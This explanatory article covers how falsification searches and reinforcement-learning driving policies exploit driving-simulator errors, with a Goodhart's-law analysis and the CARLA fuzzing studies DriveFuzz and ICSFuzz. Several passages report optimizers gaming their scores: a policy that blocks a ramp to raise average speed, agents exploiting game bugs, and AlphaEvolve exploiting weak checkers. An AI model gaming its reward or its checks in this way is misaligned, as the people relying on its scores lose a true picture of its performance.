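# How scenario searches and learned driving policies exploit driving simulator errors

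## What are simulator artifacts, and how do they get exploited?

A driving simulator is a program that computes how a vehicle moves on a virtual road, what its sensors would detect and how other road users behave. Companies and researchers test automated driving systems in simulators because the most dangerous situations are rare and risky to stage on a real street. They also train driving software in simulators, since learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect in traffic. CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on a video-game engine, is among the most widely used in research.

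Every simulator has *simulator artifacts*, which are features of its physics, images, traffic or scoring that do not correspond to the real world. An engineer who runs ten hand-written scenarios and watches the recordings may never encounter one, or may spot it immediately. An automated algorithm, however, tries thousands of scenarios, or drives for the equivalent of many years, and keeps whatever scores best. The score is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for safety on the road, and the simulator computes it, so the simulator's errors can affect it. Getting a better score through an artifact is called *simulator exploitation*. The term does not imply intent, because the algorithm does not distinguish the simulator's errors from its accurate parts.

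### One step of a simulation

Suppose a simulated car approaches a crosswalk and has to brake for a pedestrian. The car being tested or trained is called the *ego vehicle*. Its *driving policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, whether programmers wrote that rule or training produced it. Simulated time advances in short steps. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used steps of 0.1 seconds to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia.

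At the start of a step, the simulator has a description of the scene, including the position and speed of the car, the pedestrian and everything else that moves, which it uses to produce the car's observations. CARLA renders camera images and lidar scans (distance measurements by laser). In some newer systems, such as *X-World 1.6* (2026), a neural network generates the camera images instead. Simpler simulators leave out the sensors and give the policy the exact position of every object. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortcut as typical of simulators with low *fidelity*, which is how closely a simulator reproduces sensing, vehicle motion and interaction with the surroundings. If the exact positions include a pedestrian standing behind a parked van, the policy has *privileged information*, data that a deployed vehicle could not obtain.

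In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulated world pauses while the policy computes its steering and braking commands, as *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) points out. If the policy takes half a second to recognize the pedestrian, the simulated car doesn't move during that time, while a real car at 10 m/s would get 5 m closer.

Next the simulator applies the commands and moves the car, and the sensors sample the new scene. *Can Aerial VLA Models Cooperate?* (2026) describes this order for an extension of CARLA that adds drones. The pedestrian moves in the same step. Under *log replay*, simulated road users repeat recorded movements, so the pedestrian keeps to the recorded path and pace even if the car arrives two seconds earlier than the recorded car did. According to *RLFTSim* (2026), this is why even perfectly recorded traffic becomes unrealistic once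 the ego vehicle drives differently from the recorded car. A *reactive agent* is a road user that responds to the ego vehicle. Reactive cars often use the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a car-following formula that sets acceleration from the car's own speed and the gap ahead. Some training set-ups mix replayed and reactive agents. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), some agents follow recordings so that the traffic yields less.

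The last is the *oracle*, the part of a test that decides whether a run passed or failed. In one test with a pedestrian crossing the road, Sorokin and colleagues count a run as a failure if the car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian while still moving.

Errors can enter at any of these points. Take the physics. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and brakes fully at the moment the pedestrian steps out 6 m ahead. Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction between tires and road, and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². With μ = 1.0 the car stops after 5.1 m and the pedestrian is unhurt. With μ = 0.7 it needs 7.3 m and strikes the pedestrian at about 4 m/s. A simulator that uses one value where the road has the other gets the outcome wrong, in one direction or the other, and the same holds for the other parts of the loop:

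| Part of the simulation | Error that makes the car look worse | Error that makes the car look better |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Too little grip: the car slides into a pedestrian it would have missed | Too much grip: the car stops short of a pedestrian it would have hit |
| Camera image | The pedestrian appears as a smear that the detector overlooks | The pedestrian stands out more sharply than a real one would |
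| Pedestrian behavior | The pedestrian accelerates into the car's path faster than a person can | The pedestrian always jumps clear |
| Collision detection | The pedestrian's outline is too large, so a near pass counts as contact | The detector overlooks a real contact |

*ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a run in the CARLA simulator in which the corner of a car hits a bicycle's rear wheel and knocks the bicycle over, but the collision detector does not register the hit. Other errors occur in camera scenes that a neural network reconstructs from a recorded drive. These scenes get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, so the training set-up in *Argus* (2026) ends a drive when the car strays 4 m to either side.

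Many artifacts are harmless. A slightly wrong shade of gray in the sky, for example, may not change how the car brakes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes how a discrepancy may alter the system's behavior, which may in turn alter the test verdict, and recommends checking whether a given discrepancy affects the verdict.

### Two loops: changing the scenario, changing the policy

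*Falsification* is automated search for a scenario in which a system violates a stated safety requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines this formally. Let x be a sequence of disturbances, such as the pedestrian's acceleration at every step, let f(x) be the run that the simulator produces from it, and let ψ be the safety requirement. Falsification looks for an x such that f(x) violates ψ. The search can change only the disturbances, while the driving system and the simulator stay fixed. Random sampling may take very long if failures are rare, so most searches are guided by a graded measure, such as the smallest distance between car and pedestrian during the run. A near miss then indicates that the search is getting closer to a failure.

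In search-based testing, an optimization algorithm uses this graded value to choose the next scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues define each scenario in their pedestrian test by three numbers, which are the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. An evolutionary algorithm runs a batch of 20 scenarios, keeps the more critical ones, recombines their numbers, adds small random changes and runs the next batch.

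An alternative is to train an adversarial agent, which earns a reward when the driving system fails. Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese (2021), in *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge*, trained one to pick the starting conditions and the speed profile of a car in front of an adaptive cruise controller. The agent of Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead intervenes at every step, steering pedestrians at a crosswalk and adding noise to the car's measurements of them. If a run ends without a collision, the agent receives a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance left between car and pedestrian. Smaller penalties for unlikely movements push it toward the crash that is most probable under an assumed model of how pedestrians walk.

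In policy training the roles are reversed, and the driving policy is what changes. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts, receives a numerical reward at each step, and an algorithm adjusts it so that the rewards add up to more. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Sisask and colleagues gave 0.25 for each waypoint reached and a penalty for hitting another vehicle that grows with speed, along with smaller terms for comfort, lane position and the like. One of their policies went through 630 years' worth of simulated driving this way. (Adversarial agents often learn by reinforcement learning too. What separates the two loops is whether the environment or the driver is learning.)

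### Passing and failing, in simulation and on the road

Compare a simulated run with the corresponding real one, and there are four possible outcomes:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated car passes** | Correct pass | Missed failure |
| **Simulated car fails** | Spurious failure | Genuine failure |

A *spurious failure* is a failure reported in simulation that would not occur in the corresponding real situation, such as a car sliding into a pedestrian only because the virtual road is too slippery. A *missed failure* is a real failure that the simulation does not produce, as when the virtual tires grip too well, or does not report, as when the collision detector fails to register contact. A spurious failure wastes engineers' time and may lead them to reject a sound system, while a missed failure leaves a dangerous system in service.

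*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulation results with track tests of a real car. In the scenario, the car turns right across the path of a pedestrian who hesitates halfway. The researchers picked seven tests from simulation and repeated them on a track with a pedestrian dummy, for 23 runs in total. Of the eight runs of tests that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe on the track, including one collision, and three were safe. Of the fifteen runs of tests that had passed, fourteen were safe and one was a near miss.

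The simulator may not have caused all four mismatches. The track equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so someone watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. GPS error could shift the car's starting point, and the driving software ran on different computers in the car and in the lab. The real car's results also varied between runs: one test that failed in simulation was unsafe in two of its four track runs and safe in the other two. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look for a simulator artifact, but it is not enough on its own to establish one.

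Usually no track result is available to check a simulated failure against. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70-meter road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. They look for *simulator-agnostic failures*, which recur when the same scenario runs in other simulators, and treat these as real defects. This filter is sensible, but it can miss errors that the simulators may share.

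### Crashes that are not artifacts

A strange-looking simulated crash need not be spurious. In Fremont's hesitating pedestrian scenario, only 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. Yet people do stop halfway across a road, and the real car did hit the dummy, apparently because its perception software failed to detect it for at least a second. Falsification is meant to find rare but possible events like this.

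Other failures come from a flaw in the test specification. Fremont and colleagues required at least 2.5 m between the center of the car and the center of the pedestrian. The car is much longer than it is wide, so at 2.4 m the pedestrian's center could be 30 cm from the front bumper or nearly 1.5 m from the door, and both count as equally unsafe. Some runs on a real track also broke the rule without coming close to a collision, so improving the simulator would not fix the problem.

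Koren and colleagues encountered a different flaw of this kind when they defined failure as any collision. In two of their three crosswalk scenarios, the search returned crashes that they blamed on the pedestrian. In one of these, the pedestrian nearly stopped in the road and then turned hard into the car. The third scenario revealed a fault in the driving system, a modified IDM, which braked too late because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the curb. They proposed counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. An *at-fault collision*, in this sense, is one attributed to the ego vehicle under a stated rule of responsibility.

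Some tests also produce crashes that no driver could have prevented. In the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark, one test makes a pedestrian appear 12 to 15 m ahead and cross at more than twice walking pace. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car at 15 m/s needs 16.4 m to stop. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, and Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) object in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* that the benchmark does not check whether such an accident was avoidable. Their own method generates only tests that the car could get through safely, given how well it can brake. Favrin and colleagues apply a similar check to starting conditions before each run.

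By the definitions above, failures caused by a flawed rule or an unavoidable crash belong in the "genuine failure" cell because the real car would fail the same test, but they are not evidence of a defect in the car. A count of simulated collisions alone is therefore hard to interpret, as *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues at length. For the same reason, *WM-Cov* (2026) sorts failures into valid ones, invalid scenarios and artifacts before counting any of them as evidence.

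### Why the two loops mislead in opposite directions

A falsification search keeps the scenarios in which the car does worst. If the simulated road is too slippery in one corner of the map, crashes are easy to produce there, and the search will tend to end up there. If an error helps the car, the run looks safe and the search moves on. The resulting list of failures is therefore likely to over-represent errors that make the car look worse.

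Policy training, by contrast, keeps the behavior that earns the most reward, so it favors simulator errors that make a policy look better. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could manage, because the simulator didn't limit their grip. After the team added a friction limit, a car that entered a curve too fast ran wide. The policy also exploited a gap in the scoring. The simulator represented a red light as a colored line across the lane entering the intersection and penalized crossing it, so the policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid the line. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, studied robots rather than cars and explain that, in general, an optimizer will use a flaw in the physics whenever the flaw improves the simulated result.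 They also show that simulation overestimates the performance of a policy chosen this way on average, even when the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased.

The rule has exceptions. A policy trained with oversized pedestrian outlines may learn to stay farther from pedestrians than it needs to, and would then do better on the road than its score suggests. Errors that make the driving look safer than it is also affect falsification, although the search does not favor them. If the detector misses a glancing contact with the pedestrian, the search does not record a crash and drops the scenario, so the engineers never learn of it. A policy trained with the same detector is not penalized for the contact, and may learn to pass that close every time.

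## Why does optimization seek out a simulator's errors?

A search keeps the scenarios with the highest scores, and high scores contain more error than average ones do. A simple model shows why. Write the simulator's score for a scenario as

S = T + E

where T is the scenario's true severity (how dangerous it would be on a real road) and E is the simulator's error. Across all the scenarios that a search might try, let T follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let E follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², independent of T. Only about 1 scenario in 740 then has a T above 3. The simulator has no overall bias in this model. It exaggerates the danger as often as it underestimates it, and σ sets the typical size of the error.

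### How much of a high score is real

Suppose the search returns a scenario with score s. If its true severity is t, the error must be s − t. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of t given the score is therefore proportional to

exp(−t²/2) × exp(−(s − t)²/(2σ²)).

The exponent is quadratic in t, so this is again a normal distribution, and completing the square gives its mean and variance:

E[T | S = s] = s/(1 + σ²) and Var[T | S = s] = σ²/(1 + σ²).

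(E with square brackets is an expected value, not the error.)

With σ = 0.5, the expected severity is s/1.25, so on average 80% of an extreme score is real. A scenario that scores 4 has an expected severity of 3.2 and an expected error of 0.8. With σ = 1, only half of the score is real, so the expected severity and error are both 2. The errors still average zero across all scenarios, but they average above zero among the top scores because an error that exaggerates the danger raises a scenario's score.

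False alarms can be more common than these percentages suggest. Suppose a real car crashes whenever T exceeds 3. A scenario that scores 4 has a 67% chance of being a real crash if σ = 0.5, but only an 8% chance if σ = 1. In the second case, 92% of these failures are spurious even though half of the score is real.

Independence is a strong assumption, because tire-model errors are probably larger in severe scenarios with hard braking and sliding than in gentle cruising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out the normal case with a covariance c between T and E. In the notation used here, the real share of a very high score becomes (1 + c)/(1 + σ² + 2c). With σ = 0.5, a correlation of +0.5 between severity and error lowers the share from 80% to 71%, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 100%.

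The score is also less informative about severity among the highest-scoring scenarios. With σ = 1 and independent errors, the correlation between score and severity is 0.71 across all scenarios. Among those scoring above a high threshold m, it shrinks roughly as 1.4/m. The ten highest-scoring scenarios may well be dangerous, but their order gives little indication of which is the most dangerous.

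A guided search can do worse than this model predicts, because its scenarios are not independent draws. An evolutionary algorithm breeds each batch from the best scenarios so far, so a single large error in one batch can carry over to many scenarios in the next.

### When the top scores are almost all error

Software errors can be far larger than a normal distribution would predict. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulator. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that a creature that knocked two corners of its body together in a certain way triggered a bug that threw it into the air.

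To see what rare, large errors do to a search, keep T as before but change E. Let the simulator be exact in 99% of scenarios. In the other 1% it adds an error of at least 1, and the probability that this error exceeds x is 1/x³. The scenarios at each score then look like this:

| Score | Share of scenarios with an error | Average true severity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 98% | 1.2 |
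| 8 | Nearly 100% | 0.5 |

True severity above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million scenarios, while an error above 5 occurs about once in 12,500. Almost every scenario that scores 5 is therefore fairly ordinary, with a large error added to its true severity. From a score of 3 upward, searching for higher scores finds less dangerous scenarios.

The error in this example has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens in the limit under four conditions:

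- T and E are independent.
- T has a finite mean.
- E is subexponential. Roughly, when two independent errors add up to a huge total, one of them accounts for almost all of it. Formally, P(E₁ + E₂ > x)/P(E > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- T has a sufficiently lighter tail than E, so that tᵖ·P(T > t)/P(E > t) approaches 0 for some p above 1.

Under these conditions, E[T | S ≥ t] approaches E[T] as the threshold t rises, so the scenarios with the highest S are, on average, no more dangerous than scenarios picked at random.

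Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, but this theorem applies to any sum of two such quantities. They add that the two quantities don't seem to be independent in practice, and that the two reward models they measured appeared to have light tails. Whether a driving simulator's errors have heavy tails has to be measured for each simulator.

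Goodhart's law began as Charles Goodhart's remark about monetary economics and is now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimization doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms it. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form in which the error tends to be largest where the true value is smallest, and optimizing the measure drives the true value to its minimum. A driving counterpart might be a simulator whose worst glitch occurs when parked cars overlap at the start of a run and fly apart. A search for dangerous scenarios would then select parking-lot scenarios that are milder than a random sample.

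### Choosing the best policy in simulation

Policy training selects for low severity, so the signs reverse. Let S now be the severity of a policy's driving in simulation, and T its severity on the road. With σ = 0.5, a policy with S = −3 has an expected T of −2.4 and an expected error of −0.6. It is safer than a typical candidate, but less safe than its simulated score suggests. If errors that make driving look safe have heavy tails, the policy that looks best in simulation may be no safer than the average candidate.

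Muratore and colleagues describe a related effect, *simulation optimization bias*, which arises when training samples only some of the possible simulator settings. Let ξ be one setting, such as a combination of road friction, vehicle mass and control delay. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected total reward of policy θ in that setting, and J(θ) its average over the whole distribution of settings. Training on n sampled settings maximizes the sample average Ĵₙ(θ) rather than J(θ).

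For any policy fixed in advance, the sample average is unbiased: E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = J(θ). The best score in the sample, however, is at least as high as the score of that policy, so maxĴₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ). Taking expected values of both sides gives E[maxĴₙ] ≥ J(θ). This holds for every θ, including the one that is truly best, and therefore

E[maxĴₙ] ≥ max J.

The difference between the two sides is the simulation optimization bias, and it cannot be negative.

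A small example shows where the optimism comes from. Suppose the friction coefficient is equally likely to be 0.7 (slippery) or 1.0 (grippy). A cautious policy scores 5 on either road, while a fast one scores 10 on the grippy road and −4 on the slippery one, so their true averages are 5 and 3. If training uses a single sampled setting, half the time the sample is grippy and training picks the fast policy, with a score of 10. Otherwise it picks the cautious one, with a score of 5. The winning score averages 7.5, although no policy has a true average above 5, and the chosen policies' true scores average only 4. With two samples, the winning score averages 6.25 and the true score averages 4.5.

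On average, the optimism shrinks or stays the same as n grows. An average over n + 1 settings equals the mean of the n + 1 averages that each leave out one setting. Choosing the best policy separately for each of these smaller averages does at least as well as choosing one policy for all of them, so the expected maximum is at least as high with n settings as with n + 1.

Muratore and colleagues also tested whether policies trained in simulation transfer to two laboratory machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single model of each machine solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. Most policies trained on randomized settings did transfer.

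The inequality does not capture errors that every simulated setting shares. Its derivation assumes that the sample average is an unbiased estimate of real-world performance, which requires the real world to behave like another draw from the same distribution. A third policy in the example might brush past pedestrians. The collision detector misses light contact at both friction values, so this policy earns 8 in every simulated setting, while its true value is −20. As n grows, training settles on this policy, the winning score converges to 8, and the simulation optimization bias goes to zero, but the gap of 28 between simulation and road remains. Testing more friction values would not reveal this gap, so detecting it takes evidence from outside the simulator. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses such evidence, adjusting the distribution of settings based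 on returns measured on the real system.

### A proxy that fails once a policy optimizes it

So far E has been treated as given, but in policy training the size of the error depends on which states and actions the policy visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this dependence. Given a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, a reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

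The correlation requirement rules out trivial cases, such as a car that learns to crash when it is rewarded for crashing, because that reward is not a reasonable stand-in for safety.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulation in which cars on a ramp merge into highway traffic. A learned policy controls some of the cars, and the Intelligent Driver Model controls the rest. The goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In normal driving, a higher average speed goes with a shorter commute. But merging slows down the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp. The learned policy therefore stops its car on the ramp permanently, which raises the average speed but leaves everyone behind that car waiting indefinitely.

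Laidlaw and colleagues measured a true reward of about −2,280 for the human-like base policy, −57,380 for the policy trained on average speed, and −930 for one trained directly on commute time. Average speed was a good proxy in the traffic its designers had in mind, since human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. The optimized policy moved outside those conditions, to a situation where a higher average speed no longer meant a higher true reward.

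More capable optimizers were more likely to find the exploit. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, small neural networks learned to merge, while large ones learned to block the ramp, with a sudden drop in true reward between the two. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this drop.

Reward hacking, under this definition, is narrower than simulator exploitation. A policy that takes curves at impossible speeds in simulation, but still drives better on the road than the base policy, exploits the simulator without reward hacking.

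### Is the reward wrong, or the simulator?

The ramp policy does not depend on any fault in the simulated traffic. If a real car stopped on a real ramp, the highway traffic would also move faster, and the same formula would also give a better score. To separate the two kinds of error, let R be the score that the same formula would give if the run took place on a real road. Then

E = (S − R) + (R − T).

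S − R is the simulator's error, and R − T is the scoring formula's error. Better physics reduces only the first. Fixing the ramp policy requires a different formula, such as one that counts waiting time.

Pan and colleagues found the other kind of exploit in the Atari game Riverraid, where they rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game clock runs on. The reward for survival was reasonable, so the remedy is to fix the bug. The two exploits that Sisask and colleagues found need different fixes, with better physics for the fast cornering and a better scoring rule for the swerve around red lights.

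Scoring errors are common in published work on driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that train driving policies by reinforcement learning. They judged that 13 rewarded how the car drove as well as the outcome, for example by penalizing lane changes or rewarding the car for staying near the center of its lane. A penalty on lane changes discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian, even in a perfect simulator.

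### Exploits outside driving

Researchers have known about physics exploits for decades. When Sims evolved creatures to swim, his simulator used the Euler method, which calculates motion in small steps and treats velocity as constant within each one. This works well for slow movements, but with fast ones the errors add up. Lehman and colleagues recount that some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, gained energy from these errors and swam at unrealistic speeds.

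In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for the cable brakes that stop planes on an aircraft carrier. Gentle braking scored well. The algorithm almost immediately found solutions with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These solutions braked so violently that they would have been disastrous on a real carrier, but the computed force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as no stress on the plane or pilot.

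Some exploits appear only after very long training. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters and to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to get in, and the researchers expected no further strategies. After 380 million games, the seekers began climbing onto boxes and riding them to the shelter. Since the first game, the simulator had let agents push themselves along whether or not they stood on the ground, so an agent gripping the box beneath it could move both.

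Fixing one flaw may expose another. Lehman and colleagues describe an algorithm that searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their model, the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. After Sims patched his simulator, however, the creatures evolved many realistic ways to move.

Recent AI systems find similar loopholes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for searching over programs, exploited checkers that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases from across machine learning and argues that large modern models can make such failures worse.

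### When more search does no harm

A longer search can still give better evidence, and it does when errors are normally distributed. Take σ = 1 and draw 1,000 scenarios at random. The highest score averages 4.6, of which 2.3 is true severity. With a million scenarios, it averages 6.9, of which 3.4 is true severity. The top scenario's score contains more error, but the scenario is also more dangerous. Kwa and colleagues proved a more general result for independent errors with sufficiently light tails. If true severity has no upper limit, its expected value among scenarios that score above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

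However, there is a limit to how severe a real crash can be, because cars can collide only so fast. Once a search has found the worst physically possible crashes, any further increase in the score must come from simulator errors.

Bounded errors give a stronger guarantee. If the error never exceeds b in either direction, a scenario with score s has a true severity of at least s − b, no matter how long the search ran or how it chose scenarios. Similarly, if every policy's simulated return is within b of its real return, the policy that looks best in simulation is at most 2b worse on the road than the truly best one. The gap can reach 2b because the chosen policy's score may be up to b too high and the best policy's score up to b too low.

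But the bound has to apply to the whole drive. An error of at most δ in each step's reward can add up to δ/(1 − γ) over a long run, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 100δ. Errors in the physics can compound further because each one changes the situation in which the next step begins.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) shows that if a policy is trained on randomized simulators from a class that is finite or sufficiently smooth, its average loss per step relative to the best possible policy tends toward zero on long runs. Imperfect rewards also often do little damage. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, four of the nine flawed proxies did not lower the true reward.

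Checking the failures a search finds can also raise the share that are genuine. Suppose a search returns 100 failures, of which 70 are spurious, and a follow-up test rejects nine in ten of the spurious ones while keeping all the genuine ones. That leaves 37 failures, 30 of them genuine, so the genuine share rises from 30% to 81%. A longer search would then supply more candidates but require more checking. However, the test must not share the error that produced the false alarms, because rerunning a scenario with the same faulty collision code would reproduce the same crash.

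## How do physics and collision-detection errors create false failures and hide real ones?

In a simulated crash, the physics engine calculates how the vehicles move and what happens when they touch, and the collision detector reports the contact to the test. CARLA's physics engine was built for games, which only have to look right to the player, so it uses approximations that matter when a test result depends on a few centimeters.

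### How an engine computes motion and contact

CARLA updates its world 20 times a second by default, according to *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin). Each step therefore lasts 0.05 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s moves 1.5 m.

An engine that checks for overlapping objects only at the end of each step can miss brief contacts. Suppose a pedestrian is walking out of the car's path at 1.5 m/s and has 5 cm to go when the bumper arrives. The overlap lasts 0.05/1.5 = 0.033 seconds, which is shorter than a step, so there is a one-in-three chance that it begins and ends between two checks. If it does, the simulated car passes the test even though a real car would have clipped the pedestrian. The engine would still detect a pedestrian who stayed in the car's path, because the car is about 4.5 m long and would overlap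 with the pedestrian at three or four checks in a row.

Long time steps can also make a contact too violent. At the first check after impact, the bumper may already be more than a meter inside the other object. Many engines then push the two apart, harder the deeper the overlap is. To remove an overlap of 0.3 m within one 0.05 s step, the objects have to separate at 6 m/s, even if they were barely moving before. Some engines cap this speed. They can also test the whole volume that an object sweeps through, or divide each step into shorter substeps. With five substeps, the car moves 0.3 m between checks.

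The same push can occur before anyone has driven. Simulators *spawn* objects, meaning they place them in the scene at the start of a run. If parked cars overlap when they spawn, the push makes them fly apart.

Engines also save time by checking for collisions between simple shapes, such as boxes and capsules, instead of comparing every visible surface. If a car's corners are rounded with a radius of 30 cm, the corner of a box drawn around it sticks out 12 cm beyond the bodywork, and a cyclist who passes through that gap counts as hit. But if the simplified shape leaves out the side mirrors, a mirror can pass through a cyclist's arm without the engine detecting a collision.

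Tires and suspension determine where the car is when the engine checks for contact. Simulators commonly model the suspension as springs and dampers and compute each spring's force once per step. If a spring is stiff, the wheel can overshoot its resting position before the next update, and the next force then throws it back even farther. With semi-implicit Euler, a common method, an undamped spring becomes unstable when ωΔt exceeds 2, where Δt is the step length and ω = √(k/m) for a spring of stiffness k carrying mass m.

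The part of a car's body that rests on one wheel might have m = 400 kg and k = 25,000 N/m. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, ωΔt is 0.4, where ω = √(k/m), and the simulation is stable. The wheel itself might weigh 40 kg and bounce on a tire with k = 200,000 N/m, which raises ωΔt to 3.5. Its simulated bounces grow until the tire leaves the road and can't brake the car. The car may then hit an obstacle it should have stopped for, even though the simulator uses the right friction coefficient. Substeps of 0.01 seconds reduce the wheel's ωΔt to 0.7.

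Simulators are even less reliable after an impact. Many model cars as rigid bodies that never crumple. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) explain that such simulators cannot reproduce crashes accurately. They instead used BeamNG.tech, a *soft-body* simulator, which computes how a vehicle deforms. The difference matters a lot if a test's score depends on how severe the crash was or whether a second one followed, but little if the test ends at the first contact.

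### DriveFuzz: 30 bugs in the driving systems, three in the simulator

*Fuzzing* means testing software with large numbers of automatically altered inputs. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) built DriveFuzz, a fuzzer for CARLA. They used it to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, and Behavior Agent, a simpler one that comes with CARLA.

DriveFuzz started from 40 routes that the driving system could complete on an empty road. It added vehicles, pedestrians and invisible slippery patches, and varied their positions and other properties along with the weather. A run failed if the car hit something, broke a traffic rule or stood still for 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. If the car got through, DriveFuzz gave the run a driving-quality score:

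score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/d)

Here d is the smallest distance to another road user and c is an adjustable weight. DriveFuzz based the next round on the run with the lowest score. In six-hour trials on Autoware, it found an average of 19 misbehaviors with this guidance and 10 without it.

Kim and colleagues also tried to keep impossible scenes out of the search. DriveFuzz spawns road users a few meters apart and away from buildings, and limits vehicles to about 20 mph and pedestrians to about 6 mph. It averaged around 300 retries per run to get a valid scene, so random placement evidently fails very often.

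The search turned up 33 new bugs. The researchers replayed the recordings, checked sensing, perception, planning and control in turn, and attributed 17 bugs to Autoware, 13 to Behavior Agent and three to CARLA. In one Autoware bug, the perception software recognized a vehicle that cut in ahead of the car, but the planner did not command a stop. Behavior Agent checked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it hit things when it turned into another lane.

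One of the CARLA bugs caused a false failure in which Autoware, turning left at an intersection, ran wide and crashed into a building. The recorded commands showed that Autoware had steered more and more to the left, but CARLA had not applied the steering properly. Another bug was a map error that listed a dead end as a valid lane. The route planner sent the car there, and it got stuck behind some gas tanks. The third bug was that CARLA occasionally gave inconsistent results. All three looked like misbehavior by the car until debugging traced them to the simulator.

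Some of the other 30 attributions are debatable. In one case, Behavior Agent kept accelerating while its wheels spun on a slippery patch, and lost control when they gripped again. Kim and colleagues blame the agent for lacking electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Production cars normally have this function in the braking system, so a real car running the same software might have recovered. By publication, developers had confirmed eight of the new Autoware bugs, two of the CARLA bugs and none of the Behavior Agent bugs.

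The researchers also tested their collision oracle, which uses CARLA's detector. They had a fast vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind at 100 locations, and the detector registered all 100 crashes, although a full rear-end impact is about the easiest collision to detect.

### ICSFuzz: collisions that CARLA did not report

Fu and colleagues searched for collisions that CARLA's detector misses. Their tool, ICSFuzz, draws a bounding box around the car and another around the object it may have struck, then divides the volume the boxes share by the total volume they cover. If this ratio reaches a set threshold and the detector has not reported a collision, ICSFuzz records an *ignored collision*.

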